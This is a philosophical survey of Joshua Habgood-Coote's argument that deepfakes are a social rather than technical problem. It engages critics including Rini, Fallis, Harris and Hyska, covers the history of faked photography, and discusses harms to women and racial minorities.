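# Joshua Habgood-Coote on deepfakes as a social and political problem

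## The fear of a collapse of knowledge, and Habgood-Coote's reply

A deepfake is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with deep learning, a technique in which a computer program learns patterns from a very large number of examples. In the familiar face-swap, the program builds a model of one person's face from existing footage and lays it over footage of someone else. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) traces the word to the username of a Reddit member who gave away a tool for making such videos. The press picked up the story in December 2017, and within months some commentators were warning that video in general would lose its credibility.

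Joshua Habgood-Coote, a lecturer at the University of Leeds, works mainly on epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and the philosophy of language. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he argued that those who warn of a collapse of knowledge misdescribe how people learn from video.

Habgood-Coote opposes what he calls the epistemic apocalypse narrative, which centres on three claims: deepfakes will do terrible damage to the ways societies acquire and share knowledge, they have no historical precedent, and the solutions to them are technological. One of his main examples is a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* by Franklin Foer, who expected fabricated video to destroy faith in "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality". That same spring, the technologist Aviv Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, warned of an "infopocalypse" and called for new technical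 infrastructure to prove when and where a camera had captured a video. Ovadya also wanted review boards for AI research and changes to what social media platforms reward, so he only partly fits the claim that the solutions are technological. Habgood-Coote admits that his sketch of the narrative is a slightly exaggerated composite. He attributes the faith in technical fixes to technochauvinism, the habit of recasting social problems as technical ones, and to the post-truth narrative, according to which public life respected truth until recently.

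### Rini's backstop

Foer's worry needs further argument. Anyone can raise the possibility that a video is fake, much as anyone can raise the possibility that they are dreaming. Habgood-Coote asks what makes the possibility of fake video special, and why video should matter more than other sources. Rini offers an answer to both questions, so Habgood-Coote treats her paper as the clearest statement of the threat.

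Rini starts from testimony, the knowledge people get from one another's say-so. Nobody can check everything, so we rely on speakers to be sincere and to know what they are talking about. Speakers who regularly mislead others get a reputation as liars or idiots, which gives them a reason to be reliable. Recordings strengthen that incentive, sometimes by exposing a particular lie. Richard Nixon and his aides spent months denying that he had known early on about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he handed over a tape from June 1972 in which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks it matters more that people have a reason to describe an event carefully when they know a phone or security camera may have recorded it. She uses the term "epistemic backstop" for both effects together.

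A video could hardly serve as a backstop, settling disputes about whose word to believe, if it were only as good as the word of the person who shot it. Rini therefore borrows the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor's idea that a photograph gives perceptual knowledge, the same sort we get from seeing for ourselves, while a painting gives testimonial knowledge, because the viewer depends on the painter's honesty and skill. Her example is Leo von Klenze's 19th-century painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento, in Sicily. Rini had been there and thought the painting looked wrong, and a photograph settled the matter. Von Klenze had chosen an angle from which nobody can actually see the temple.

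Deepfakes would end this arrangement. Once viewers know that anyone could have fabricated a video, they must either trust whoever made it or work out how likely a forgery is, so they no longer simply see what happened. Rini expects the change to come through public disputes that she calls backstop crises, in which a damning tape of a politician appears, the politician calls it a deepfake, and opinion splits along party lines. Her greatest fear, ahead of people believing fake recordings, is that they will stop believing genuine ones. Speakers who can dismiss any recording as fake have less reason to tell the truth.

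Why did Photoshop not bring all this about years ago? Rini's main answer is that video has been covering for still photographs. When a picture looks odd, critics ask to see the video, and nothing stands behind video in the same way. She adds that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning could produce fakes fast enough to meet a challenge overnight or to swamp a public debate. She doubts that detection software will save the situation, since forgers can train their programs against it and corrections rarely travel as far as the original lie. (Habgood-Coote cites the page on which she says this as an instance of hope in technical tools, which seems unfair to her.)

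The philosopher Don Fallis makes a more modest claim. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He takes his account of information from Brian Skyrms, and Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, explains it as follows. A signal R carries the information that S when R is more probable if S is true than if S is false:

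P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

A signal carries more information when the two probabilities are further apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a convincing video of a minister accepting a bribe appears in 50 of every 100 cases where he accepted one and in 1 of every 100 where he did not. The video is then 50 times more likely to appear if he took the bribe. If easier forgery raises the second figure to 10, the video is only five times more likely, so it is still evidence of a bribe, but much weaker. Fallis compares this to the stripes of the venomous coral snake, which carry less information as harmless lookalikes become more common.

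Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, judges Rini's argument more substantial than Fallis's. Habgood-Coote also concentrates on Rini's argument, because he thinks only a change in the kind of knowledge that video gives would support talk of losing touch with a common reality, whereas Fallis describes a reduction in degree. This is a little hasty, because such a reduction can be very large, and if the two probabilities ever became equal, viewers would learn nothing from a video. Fallis came close to saying so in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), where he said that in a world of cheap and easy deepfakes, a video would be no better as evidence than a drawing.

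### Reliance on a practice

Habgood-Coote agrees with Rini that learning from a photograph differs from taking someone's word, but he denies that it must therefore resemble seeing for oneself. People's knowledge often depends on a whole social practice working properly, rather than on one identifiable person. He takes this idea, called diffuse epistemic reliance, from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg. For example, someone who thinks "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" is relying on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip all at once.

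Goldberg applies the same idea to measuring instruments. Someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers, even if taking a reading feels like a private matter. The reading deserves belief only if these people meet decent standards. If they don't, Goldberg holds, a belief based on the instrument is unjustified even if it is true. Users may hold these people accountable, though not the thermometer itself.

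Cameras are instruments too, and Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of art, had already explained trust in photographs in a similar way. In 2016, Lopes observed that digital tools had made photographs easy to alter and that no catastrophe had followed. He thought this was because people who use photographs as evidence regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

Taken together, Lopes's and Goldberg's points undermine the starting point of Rini's story, because viewers never had the purely personal access to events that deepfakes were supposed to take away. They always relied, knowingly or not, on norms for shooting, editing and presenting footage. Passing off an inaccurate deepfake as a real video breaks those norms. So does editing a speech misleadingly, slowing it down until the speaker sounds drunk, or presenting an animation as footage of an air battle, none of which requires deep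 learning. Each violation makes video somewhat less reliable but doesn't change the kind of knowledge that video gives.

On this view, recordings can still partly serve as a backstop for testimony. A check on testimony has to be independent of the speaker under suspicion, and a well-policed practice can be independent of Nixon even though it consists of people. Habgood-Coote adds in a footnote that testimony may not need a privileged outside check, since we can test different people's reports against one another. Footage from outside any profession is harder for him to account for. Lopes was thinking of newsrooms and forensic laboratories, where fakers can expect to be punished, but many of the recordings Rini has in mind come from strangers' phones, and it is much less clear who punishes an anonymous account for a doctored clip.

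### An old kind of fake

If deepfakes merely add to existing violations, the historical record should contain earlier ones, and Habgood-Coote looks for them in the history of photography. One of his best cases is Eugène Appert, a Parisian portrait photographer. In 1871 government troops crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. Soon afterwards Appert issued a series of pictures (nine, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art) called *Crimes de la Commune*, which showed the Communards imprisoning and shooting their captives.

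Appert photographed the places where the events had happened. In his studio, he photographed hired actors posed as killers and victims. Then he cut out the figures, pasted them onto the backgrounds, put head shots of real Communards on the actors' bodies and painted in the finishing touches. He presented the results as genuine photographs, with dates and names, and they sold widely as prints and postcards. The title of his picture of the killing of the Dominicans of Arcueil even includes a street number and a time of day, half past four. In a 2023 post for a Cardiff University blog, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, Habgood-Coote calls the method the static analogue of a face-swap.

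It is uncertain how many people Appert fooled. According to the Cardiff piece, he apparently convinced a large portion of the French public. The journal paper, published two months later, is more careful. It leaves open whether people took the pictures for genuine, and adds that a historian in the 1930s believed they were real photographs of staged scenes. The French government thought the pictures powerful enough to ban for "disturbing the public peace". They also had some basis in real events, unlike many deepfakes.

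People were selling political composites of real people as documents about 150 years ago, so the claim that deepfakes have no precedent is false as it stands. Appert's case does less to answer Rini's worry about volume, since he made only a handful of pictures, by hand. But it also helps Habgood-Coote in a way the paper doesn't fully bring out. Rini thinks people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop because video could back them up, and in 1871 there was no video. Her best response is probably her point elsewhere in the paper that people today have lived with recordings all their lives and built their habits of trust around them, so they have more to lose than Appert's customers did.

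A pessimist could accept everything about diffuse reliance and still insist that deepfakes break the norms so badly that nobody should rely on video any more. Habgood-Coote thinks this argument would commit us to doubting recordings in general, old and new. Appert was one of many offenders. From the 1840s to the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated newspapers were hand-made copies, many of them embellished, and printers kept retouching after new methods let them print photographs directly. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that every photograph was altered in some way before it appeared in a newspaper. News photographers came to condemn faking only later. If violations on this scale make a practice unfit to rely on, photography was unfit for long stretches of its history. Few people who worry about deepfakes want to go that far. Habgood-Coote concludes that a practice whose members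 only partly obey its norms can still give viewers good reason to believe what they see.

A pessimist could answer Habgood-Coote by confining the doubt to, say, political clips from unknown sources. Someone can distrust the pictures in an 1890s newspaper without distrusting an astronomer's photographs from the same decade, and Habgood-Coote himself describes the record as a mixed bag of reliable and unreliable practices. The comparison with the past also holds only as long as deepfakes do not greatly exceed the old level of fakery. Habgood-Coote notes that Goldberg gives no account of beliefs based on half-observed norms. He suggests that a practice can tolerate violations short of the catastrophic, but does not specify where that threshold lies.

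### What counts as a deepfake

The technical survey *Deepfake* reports that people normally use the word both for altering existing media and for generating new media with deep learning, though no definition is generally accepted. Habgood-Coote instead applies the word to any video produced using both a recording technology and a deep learning system, whether or not the video is convincing, inaccurate or deceptive.

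On Habgood-Coote's definition, an honest holiday snapshot is a deepfake if the camera uses deep learning to focus, because the picture comes from a recording technology and a deep learning system. He accepts this result, though he finds it somewhat unintuitive. The rival definition he considers reserves the word for media that someone intends to deceive with. It would exclude famous examples such as the video in which Barack Obama seems to insult a fellow politician, whose makers were not trying to fool anyone. That is a fair objection to the rival, but it doesn't justify counting the snapshot as a deepfake. A definition could drop the intention to deceive and still require that deep learning supply or change what the picture shows.

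Footage generated from a written prompt raises the opposite problem. Habgood-Coote defines recording technology as technology that produces vivid reproductions of portions of the world, but this footage shows a scene that no camera recorded. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* describes synthetic video as having a "false appearance of indexicality", meaning that it seems to have a direct link to a real scene. Read strictly, the definition excludes such footage, although it is just what many people now mean by deepfakes. One could try to include it by appealing to the training data. Cavedon-Taylor reports an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that generated video never comes wholly from scratch, because the program learned from existing recordings. But on that reading an obvious cartoon would count too, if its program had trained on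 photographs.

The ordinary, broader usage is therefore better, even if it leaves the autofocus camera as a borderline case. The choice makes little difference to the reply to Rini, because someone who passes off invented footage as a real video breaks the same norm whether the forgery started from camera footage or a text prompt.

Habgood-Coote expected readers to think he was saying that deepfakes are nothing to worry about, and he denies this at the end of the paper. He accepts that deceptive deepfakes weaken the grounds for believing what a video shows, and he sees important reasons for pessimism about the state of public knowledge that are independent of deepfakes. He thinks people should ask how to design better norms for making and sharing recordings, rather than whether deepfakes are bad.

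## What it means to call deepfakes a social problem

Habgood-Coote proposes that deepfakes are a social problem that people have mistaken for a technical one. "Social problem" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about cause, that social conditions explain which deepfakes people make and whom they depict; about harm, that the damage a deepfake does depends on the social position of the people in it; or about remedy, that changing norms, institutions or laws would do more good than building better software.

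Habgood-Coote makes all three claims within two pages. They are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. Spam has a social cause, since people send it to make money where the police are unlikely to stop them, but it reaches rich and poor alike, and filters have reduced it more than appeals to decency have. Earthquakes have no social cause, and the best protection is a stronger building, but the poor suffer most because they live in the weakest ones. Head-on collisions hurt drivers of every class and can happen without any prejudice, but the remedy is a convention about which side of the road to use.

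A claim about the harm deepfakes cause also doesn't cover everything that can be wrong with them. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them.

### Who gets depicted, and why

Habgood-Coote's version of the claim about cause relies on the idea of a techno-social practice, a social practice shaped by the technology available to it. A technology makes some actions easier and others harder (its "affordances"), and the society around it also affects how people use it. He accepts that deep learning makes a new kind of manipulated video possible, but he thinks that whether anyone creates such a video and who appears in it depend on social context.

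The obvious way to test whether deepfakes are a social problem is to look at who appears in them. Jacobsen and Simpson (2023), in *The tensions of deepfakes*, cite a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace which found that all the targets of deepfake pornography were women. They give a technical reason, that the algorithms had only been trained on images of women. But somebody chose those images, and that choice needs explaining too, so the technical reason doesn't by itself count against Habgood-Coote.

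Later evidence makes the technical explanation look even weaker. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. About 96 per cent targeted women. The method works just as well on photographs of men, so the imbalance must come from what people want to make.

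But this supports only part of the claim. Misogyny is much older than deepfakes, so it can't by itself explain why they appeared in 2017 or why there are so many more now. Cheap tools explain both. Social conditions mostly determine who is depicted, but technology strongly affects when deepfakes appear and how many there are, so Habgood-Coote's "whether" is too strong.

### Why the social side gets missed

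Habgood-Coote blames two habits of thought. One is technochauvinism, a term he takes from Meredith Broussard and divides into three tendencies. Techno-solutionism leads people to ask how to detect fakes rather than why so many citizens distrust the media and politicians, often with good reason. Techno-optimism is the tendency to overrate what machines can do, and he thinks it has led commentators to treat a few polished, professional deepfakes as typical. Techno-fixation is the tendency to overlook the people who design and run the machines. Writers described deepfakes as if they were made at the push of a button, when the most effective ones relied on skilled impersonators who already resembled their targets.

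He thinks these tendencies are bad only because they lead people to false beliefs about politics and technology, so his criticism holds only where those beliefs are false. For techno-optimism, that depends on how good deepfakes are, which has changed a lot since he wrote.

The other habit is the post-truth narrative, which took shape after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Habgood-Coote finds three faults in both this narrative and writing about deepfakes. First, the central terms are vague. Nobody has settled whether "post-truth" means widespread bullshit, a loss of belief in truth or something else, and "infopocalypse" and "reality apathy" are no clearer. Such words encourage people to ask only whether everything is broken or basically fine, which can easily lead them to give up. Second, the history is false, because propaganda, white supremacy and European empire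 all had institutions devoted to keeping people ignorant long before 2016. Third, the politics is conservative, because it assumes that things were fine until recently and concludes that the task is to defend the institutions we had.

Habgood-Coote's example of this conservatism is Nina Schick, whom Barber (2023) describes as a political technology adviser. In her 2020 book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, Schick proposed raising public awareness, supporting credible journalism and fact-checkers, developing tools to detect fakes and authenticate genuine material, and building institutions to counter political misinformation. She called the journalism and the tools forms of defence. Habgood-Coote concedes that none of these measures is bad in itself and that the defensive ones may have some merit, but he objects that Schick concentrates on strengthening established news organisations and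 doesn't address what is wrong with them.

But only one of Schick's four proposals is mainly technical. Paying for fact-checkers is as much a social remedy as anything Habgood-Coote recommends, so what they really disagree about is whether to defend institutions or reform them. He also says very little about the underlying problems with journalism, so it is hard to judge whether her measures would address them.

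### Ignorance that nobody had to fake

Habgood-Coote's idea of institutions organised around ignorance comes from the philosopher Charles Mills. In Ferner's interview with him, *Ignorance, Innocent and Otherwise*, Mills contrasts innocent ignorance, such as not knowing about planets that no astronomer has discovered, with ignorance that people actively produce because the knowledge would threaten their peace of mind or the social order. He uses "white ignorance" for the kind that white racial domination causes and that helps to sustain it. He attributes this ignorance to schooling, inherited culture and social position, not to white people's brains.

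Mills thinks such ignorance works at two levels. For centuries, British and American citizens avoided knowing what was happening to colonised and enslaved people, and their descendants then forgot that there had been anything to deny. Habgood-Coote calls a social practice ignorance-producing if it creates or protects distorted beliefs in this way, often about a subordinated group. He expects the worst deepfakes to serve such practices, for example by spreading sexist propaganda.

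His most instructive case is colour film, which distorted people's appearance without anyone faking a picture. For decades manufacturers designed it to reproduce white skin. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, traced the bias to the film's chemistry, and the printing process was biased too. Kodak sent photo laboratories a reference picture, known as a Shirley card after the first model, so that technicians could calibrate skin tones. The model was always a light-skinned woman, and the cards often carried the word "normal". In a print calibrated this way, dark skin could come out ashen, or so black that only the eyes and teeth showed detail.

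Roth's essay *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016) describes how this changed. In the 1950s Kodak had a contract for school graduation photographs in Rochester, New York, and when black and white children sat together, the black children's features disappeared in the pictures. Parents complained and Kodak discussed it, but according to its executives the company widened the range of browns only after two groups of large customers objected in the 1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company couldn't tell its milk chocolate from its dark in advertisements, and furniture makers couldn't tell their woods apart. Improved films followed in the 1980s and 1990s.

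No one retouched these pictures or lied about them, but they still systematically misrepresented people. Lack of ability doesn't explain this, since Kodak improved the chemistry once commercially important customers asked. Roth told KALW (2014) that the people buying cameras in the 1950s were mostly white, and the company apparently saw no need to cater for anyone else. The case therefore supports a social explanation of who gets misrepresented. It also shows why we should distinguish a problem's cause from its remedy, because the remedy here was better chemistry, even though it took commercial pressure to get it.

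The example of film fits Mills's account less neatly. Roth thinks the designers had little awareness of what they were doing, which is different from not wanting to know. The example is closer to the protection of ignorance, because people assumed that film was neutral, and this made it hard for those it served badly to make their case. The photographer Syreeta McFadden suspected for years that the technology was "stacked against me", but her only evidence was her own bad pictures.

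One could say that the chocolate company had more epistemic power than the parents. Epistemic power is the ability to shape what others believe and to be believed, which people and groups have to different degrees. The term is a gloss on Habgood-Coote's view, and he doesn't use it in the 2023 paper.

In *Receptive Publics*, a later paper about public discourse in general rather than deepfakes, Habgood-Coote, Ashton and El Kassar describe a related inequality, a "listening problem". When a dominant group's interests and perspectives organise public discussion, people are badly equipped to take up ideas from oppressed groups. The paper stresses three barriers. Would-be listeners fear being shamed for a clumsy question. Speakers have to do most of the explaining, often in a tone that others choose for them, and may reasonably refuse. Hostility also destroys the cooperation that any explanation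 needs. Someone who describes a health system as structurally racist may be told that the phrase is meaningless, or that she is accusing the system's founders of bigotry.

Habgood-Coote and his co-authors build on Nancy Fraser's idea of counterpublics, spaces where marginalised people develop their own ideas before taking them to a wider audience. They want matching "receptive publics", groups that gather to listen. One example is the readers Olaudah Equiano won in Britain on his book tour of 1789 to 1794, who learned to follow the moral case against the slave trade. They also mention American men's groups of the 1970s that met to discuss feminism, some of which drifted into the anti-feminist men's rights movement. The paper is mainly background for thinking about deepfakes, and its relevance is that even an accurate recording doesn't guarantee that people will listen.

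### Sources and tensions

Keith Raymond Harris is often grouped with Habgood-Coote as less alarmed about deepfakes, for instance in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*. The two do agree that video's value as evidence never depended on the footage alone. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares the viewer to Descartes, who needed God to guarantee that his perceptions were accurate. Viewers can rely on trusted sources instead. Footage from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while a clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence however realistic it looks.

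The film case shows how the two views differ. A newspaper that printed Kodak photographs in 1960 could be an honest and competent source by ordinary standards and still misrepresent black faces in its pictures. Asking whom to trust would not have revealed the fault, because it lay in a practice the newspaper relied on. Harris's account better explains why a crude fake succeeds with an audience that trusts whoever posted it, but it isn't meant to explain why people make deepfakes of some groups and not others.

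Jacobsen and Simpson are closer to Habgood-Coote on that question. They think an old, male-dominated way of looking at women drew deepfake tools into pornography, and that the tools then intensified it. They see deepfakes as a bundle of "tensions" already present in society, continuing older conflicts over images but breaking with them in scale and availability. They therefore leave more room for novelty than Habgood-Coote, who calls deepfakes a symptom of long-running problems. But they also question whether anyone can draw a clear line between real and fake, and they worry that detection software lets companies such as Google and Meta draw it for everyone else. Habgood-Coote needs a firmer line, because his norms forbid passing off *inaccurate* recordings as real.

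### Showing and telling

The philosopher Megan Hyska raises a more serious challenge to the social account in *The politics of past and future*. Rini thought video gave viewers something like direct perception, and Habgood-Coote had replied by pointing out that recordings always depended on social norms. Hyska argues that this reply doesn't address the core of Rini's point. Even if everyone had dropped those norms in 2005, video would still have been much harder to fake than photographs. That year, *Popular Science* reassured its readers that there was no Photoshop for movies. Trust in video rested on both the norms and this difficulty, so losing the difficulty changes something important even if the norms stay the same.

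Hyska's own concern is communication, and she starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. If you tell me the sunset is beautiful, you expect me to believe it partly because I see that you want me to. If you show me by leading me to the window, you still want me to notice what you are doing, but you expect seeing the sky to convince me. In Grice's example of showing, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, so she can see that John is dead without taking Herod's word for it.

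Photographs and videos can be used to show things as long as people believe that the person presenting them couldn't, or wouldn't, have faked them. Realistic synthetic media undermine that belief. My genuine video will then persuade you only if you trust me. Because you would be relying on that trust to accept it as genuine, my video becomes a way of telling you something rather than showing it to you.

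Hyska thinks that showing people evidence, rather than just telling them about it, matters for equality, even if they end up with a true belief either way. Suppose I ask you to join a campaign against a corrupt local politician, who could retaliate by refusing your business a liquor licence. I have seen a video of his misdeeds, but you have only my word. You are taking a risk on grounds that I control, and the imbalance grows as I learn more. If I can show you the video, you no longer depend on me. Hyska thinks that choosing to show also expresses respect, and she finds the same idea among Italian anarchists who wrote in 1876 that deeds could persuade the masses without deceiving them.

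This is a real loss, though perhaps a less complete one than Hyska's argument suggests. Viewers in 2005 also had to assume that a photograph wasn't doctored, and she allows that photographs could show things then, because norms made doctoring unlikely. Showing must then be a matter of degree, and better norms could restore some of it. Several strangers' videos of the same event might also convince people who trust none of them individually. (Harris points out that AI could in principle produce a consistent set of fakes, so this won't always help.)

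Some people would also lose more than others. Hyska mentions the videos of police brutality that set off mass protests in the United States and Egypt. A police spokesman whose word is trusted can rely on testimony, but a bystander whom officials would never believe needs the video. Her argument supports Habgood-Coote's case that social position matters, but weakens his suggestion that the technology changes little.

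Hyska doesn't predict a collapse. She considers her argument compatible with Habgood-Coote's call for better norms, and she thinks synthetic media also give people new ways of telling, such as making vivid pictures of futures they hope for or fear.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky". In the fake surrender video of Volodymyr Zelensky from March 2022, the head sat off-centre on a neck of a different colour. In a matching video of Vladimir Putin, the teeth appeared and disappeared. Habgood-Coote told the University of Leeds that a convincing deepfake required expertise, large sets of images and considerable computing power. Others shared his confidence. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) reported an MIT experiment in which the leading detection program put the chance that a convincing Putin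 deepfake was artificial at 8 per cent, while human participants put it at 70 per cent.

There were already reasons for doubt. Rini and Cohen observed in 2022 that deepfakes took far less knowledge, time and money to make than other manipulated videos. Hyska cites studies from 2020 to 2022 in which people did no better than chance at spotting the best artificial faces.

His claims about skill and cost are no longer true. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2025 that adapting an image generator to a particular person took as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer.

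Making videos soon took even less effort. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made clips with matching speech from a written description. OpenAI's Sora 2 app, released that September, put users into invented scenes after they had recorded a short clip of themselves. By January 2026, people on the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in ordinary photographs by typing a request, which is nearly as easy as pressing a button.

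People also seem to be poor at spotting fakes. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of real and generated pictures. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time when they heard the two together, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. The quiz players were self-selected and neither study tested video, but the results make it unlikely that a careful look or listen will usually expose a fake.

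These studies mostly remove the context that people use in ordinary life. Participants in the MIT experiment did well partly because they asked whether Putin would say such a thing. Viewers can still ask that, or ask who posted the clip, even when the picture is flawless. So the new evidence doesn't refute Habgood-Coote's account of how people learn from recordings, and it has no bearing on his history of faked photographs. But it does refute his claim that people who feared convincing, easily made deepfakes were overrating the technology, because it can now do what they feared.

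Now that deepfakes are easier to make, the claim about cause can also explain more about who appears in them. When they were hard to make, that depended partly on whom a few skilled hobbyists happened to choose, and they often chose film stars because so much footage of them existed. Now 20 photographs are enough, so almost anyone with a social media account is a possible target, and the choice depends much more on who wants to make a deepfake of whom.

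## How deepfakes harm women and racial minorities

Habgood-Coote thinks the most serious harms of deepfakes are likely to fall on groups that already face misogyny and racism. He argues this in one paragraph near the end of his paper, first for sexual deepfakes and then for racist ones.

Habgood-Coote's argument about sexual deepfakes has three premises. Viewers mostly don't believe that the woman they see really took part. Pornography can be a kind of propaganda that upholds a misogynistic social order. And putting one woman's face on another woman's body presents women as fungible, or interchangeable. He concludes that sexual deepfakes are a threat because they spread sexist propaganda effectively, not because they persuade anyone they are real.

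### Pornography as propaganda

The argument depends mostly on the claim about propaganda, which Habgood-Coote puts forward only as a supposition ("If we think about pornography as a kind of propaganda"). He cites the philosopher Aidan McGlynn for it and traces it back to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Rae Langton. MacKinnon argued in the 1980s that pornography subordinates women by making their inequality sexually exciting. Langton added an account of how words and pictures could do this. Some speech changes people's standing as well as describing it. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that Black people could not vote, he took a right away from them. Langton argued that pornography could rank women as inferior in a similar way if its audience treats it as an authority on sex.

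Propaganda of this kind can influence people without convincing them that a particular event happened. A racist cartoon, for example, can influence people who know it is a drawing. So Habgood-Coote can say that sexual deepfakes are dangerous even if they fool nobody.

Feminists disagree about whether pornography in general works like this. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe a "porn-positive" side, which holds that careful and respectful pornography can empower women. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, adds that the harm caused by watching pornography is notoriously difficult to prove. Rini and Cohen think deepfakes avoid much of this dispute, since a defence based on performers' choices can't cover women who never chose to appear. They are right, but their point is about consent, so someone could accept it and still doubt that sexual deepfakes are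 propaganda.

Habgood-Coote's precedent for these deepfakes is the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid of the 1920s and early 1930s nicknamed the "porno-graphic". It illustrated the news with staged photographs and composites called composographs, and often printed sexualised pictures of women. One composograph from January 1927 illustrated the scandal of "Peaches" Browning, a teenager who had married a rich, middle-aged property developer known as "Daddy". Similar fears had arisen in 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts. A writer in the *New York World* imagined a fake photograph of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, and asked what such pictures would do to private reputations.

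The *Graphic* shows that a publisher could sell sexualised composites of real women decades before deep learning. It is weaker evidence for the claim about propaganda, because Habgood-Coote doesn't say what message readers took from the pictures. The newspaper also used composographs to illustrate current events, so it had little reason to make them of women unknown to the public, who are now easy targets for deepfakes.

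### Who believes the picture?

Habgood-Coote gave two reasons for thinking that sexual deepfakes don't fool people. One was that the technology wasn't good enough, which is no longer true. The other, which he took from Harris, is that viewers can use what they already know, such as that famous actors haven't starred in pornographic films. This still works for film stars, so someone who finds an explicit video of Scarlett Johansson has good reason to think it is fake, however realistic it looks.

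But if a schoolgirl's classmates receive a nude picture of her on their phones, they can't dismiss it in the same way. Teenagers do sometimes send each other nude photographs, and this one may have come from somebody they trust. Some will probably believe it's real. Others won't be sure, which may be nearly as bad for her.

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, give some evidence that this happens. In June 2024 they interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share them. Someone had put fake pictures of one woman, whom they call Taylor, on a page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". A man sent another woman, Stella,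 fake pictures of herself and told her nobody else would know whether they were real.

The study interviewed only a few people, all adults, so it can't show how often people believe such pictures. It does show that Habgood-Coote's premise is unreliable for people who aren't celebrities. A weaker version of his conclusion still holds. Sexual deepfakes may spread sexist propaganda whether or not anyone believes them, but when people believe that a private person like Taylor posed for the pictures, that belief can be a large part of the harm.

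### Interchangeable women

The idea of fungibility comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who listed it in 1995 as one of several ways of treating a person as an object. Habgood-Coote says sexual deepfakes presuppose fungibility because they treat women's faces and bodies as parts to swap around, like those of a children's toy. Rini and Cohen make a similar complaint about what the journalist Samantha Cole called "frankenporn", comparing the Reddit users who asked for a particular actress in a particular sex act to people ordering toppings on a pizza. The complaint applies to both women in each video, since the performer whose body appears didn't agree to it either.

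But Rini and Cohen also note that the people who ask for these videos want a specific celebrity, ex-girlfriend or acquaintance, and would not accept another woman's face. So the woman whose face they use is not fungible to them. The performer whose body they use is closer to fungible, although this fits newer tools less well, because a program that undresses a photograph invents a body instead of borrowing one. It is clearer that the maker ignores what either woman wants. Nussbaum listed this separately as the denial of autonomy, and it describes sexual deepfakes better than fungibility does.

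### Racist images

Habgood-Coote also worries that deepfakes could become an effective tool for white supremacist propaganda. He thinks this may be the main political danger, rather than people believing a politician said something he didn't, since politicians can always present evidence against it. He expects deepfakes to spread what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls controlling images, which are stereotypes of Black women, such as the welfare mother, that make their poverty and mistreatment seem natural or deserved.

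His best-known example is Shudu, a dark-skinned Instagram model who was revealed in 2018 to be the computer-generated creation of a white man. By 2023, according to the University of Leeds, she had nearly a quarter of a million followers and had appeared in advertisements for Samsung, Louis Vuitton and Fila. Shudu shows how a white creator can profit from a Black woman's appearance without employing a Black woman. She is a weaker example of propaganda, because her pictures are glamorous rather than demeaning and don't depict a real person. Habgood-Coote also cites an article by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who is of Asian heritage, about an app that made avatars from her selfies and undressed her without her consent. Her case is closer to his worry because it involves a real woman and a deep learning system.

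In 2023, the claim about racist propaganda was largely a prediction, but events have since given it some support. In autumn 2025, when a government shutdown threatened food stamps in the United States, AI-generated videos of Black women ranting about losing their benefits spread online. They were a clear example of the welfare-mother stereotype. Fox News ran a story that treated some of the clips as real, and later rewrote it. So the videos worked as racist propaganda partly because people believed them, which means Habgood-Coote's contrast between persuading people and spreading propaganda is too sharp.

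A few striking cases don't show how common such videos are or what they do to people's attitudes. There is some evidence, though, about whose suffering people take seriously. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom in which people judged Black women to be less harmed by sexual deepfakes than white or Asian women. This supports the idea that racism affects how people respond to victims, but it doesn't show who is targeted. Mahr (2026) complains in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that researchers have done little to study how racism affects the choice of targets.

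According to Cavedon-Taylor, the philosopher Alex Barber thinks we can treat racist deepfakes the same way as racist sketches. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that the problem is an old one. But the comparison leaves out that a realistic video, unlike a sketch, can pass for evidence that a racist stereotype is true.

### The wrong to the woman herself

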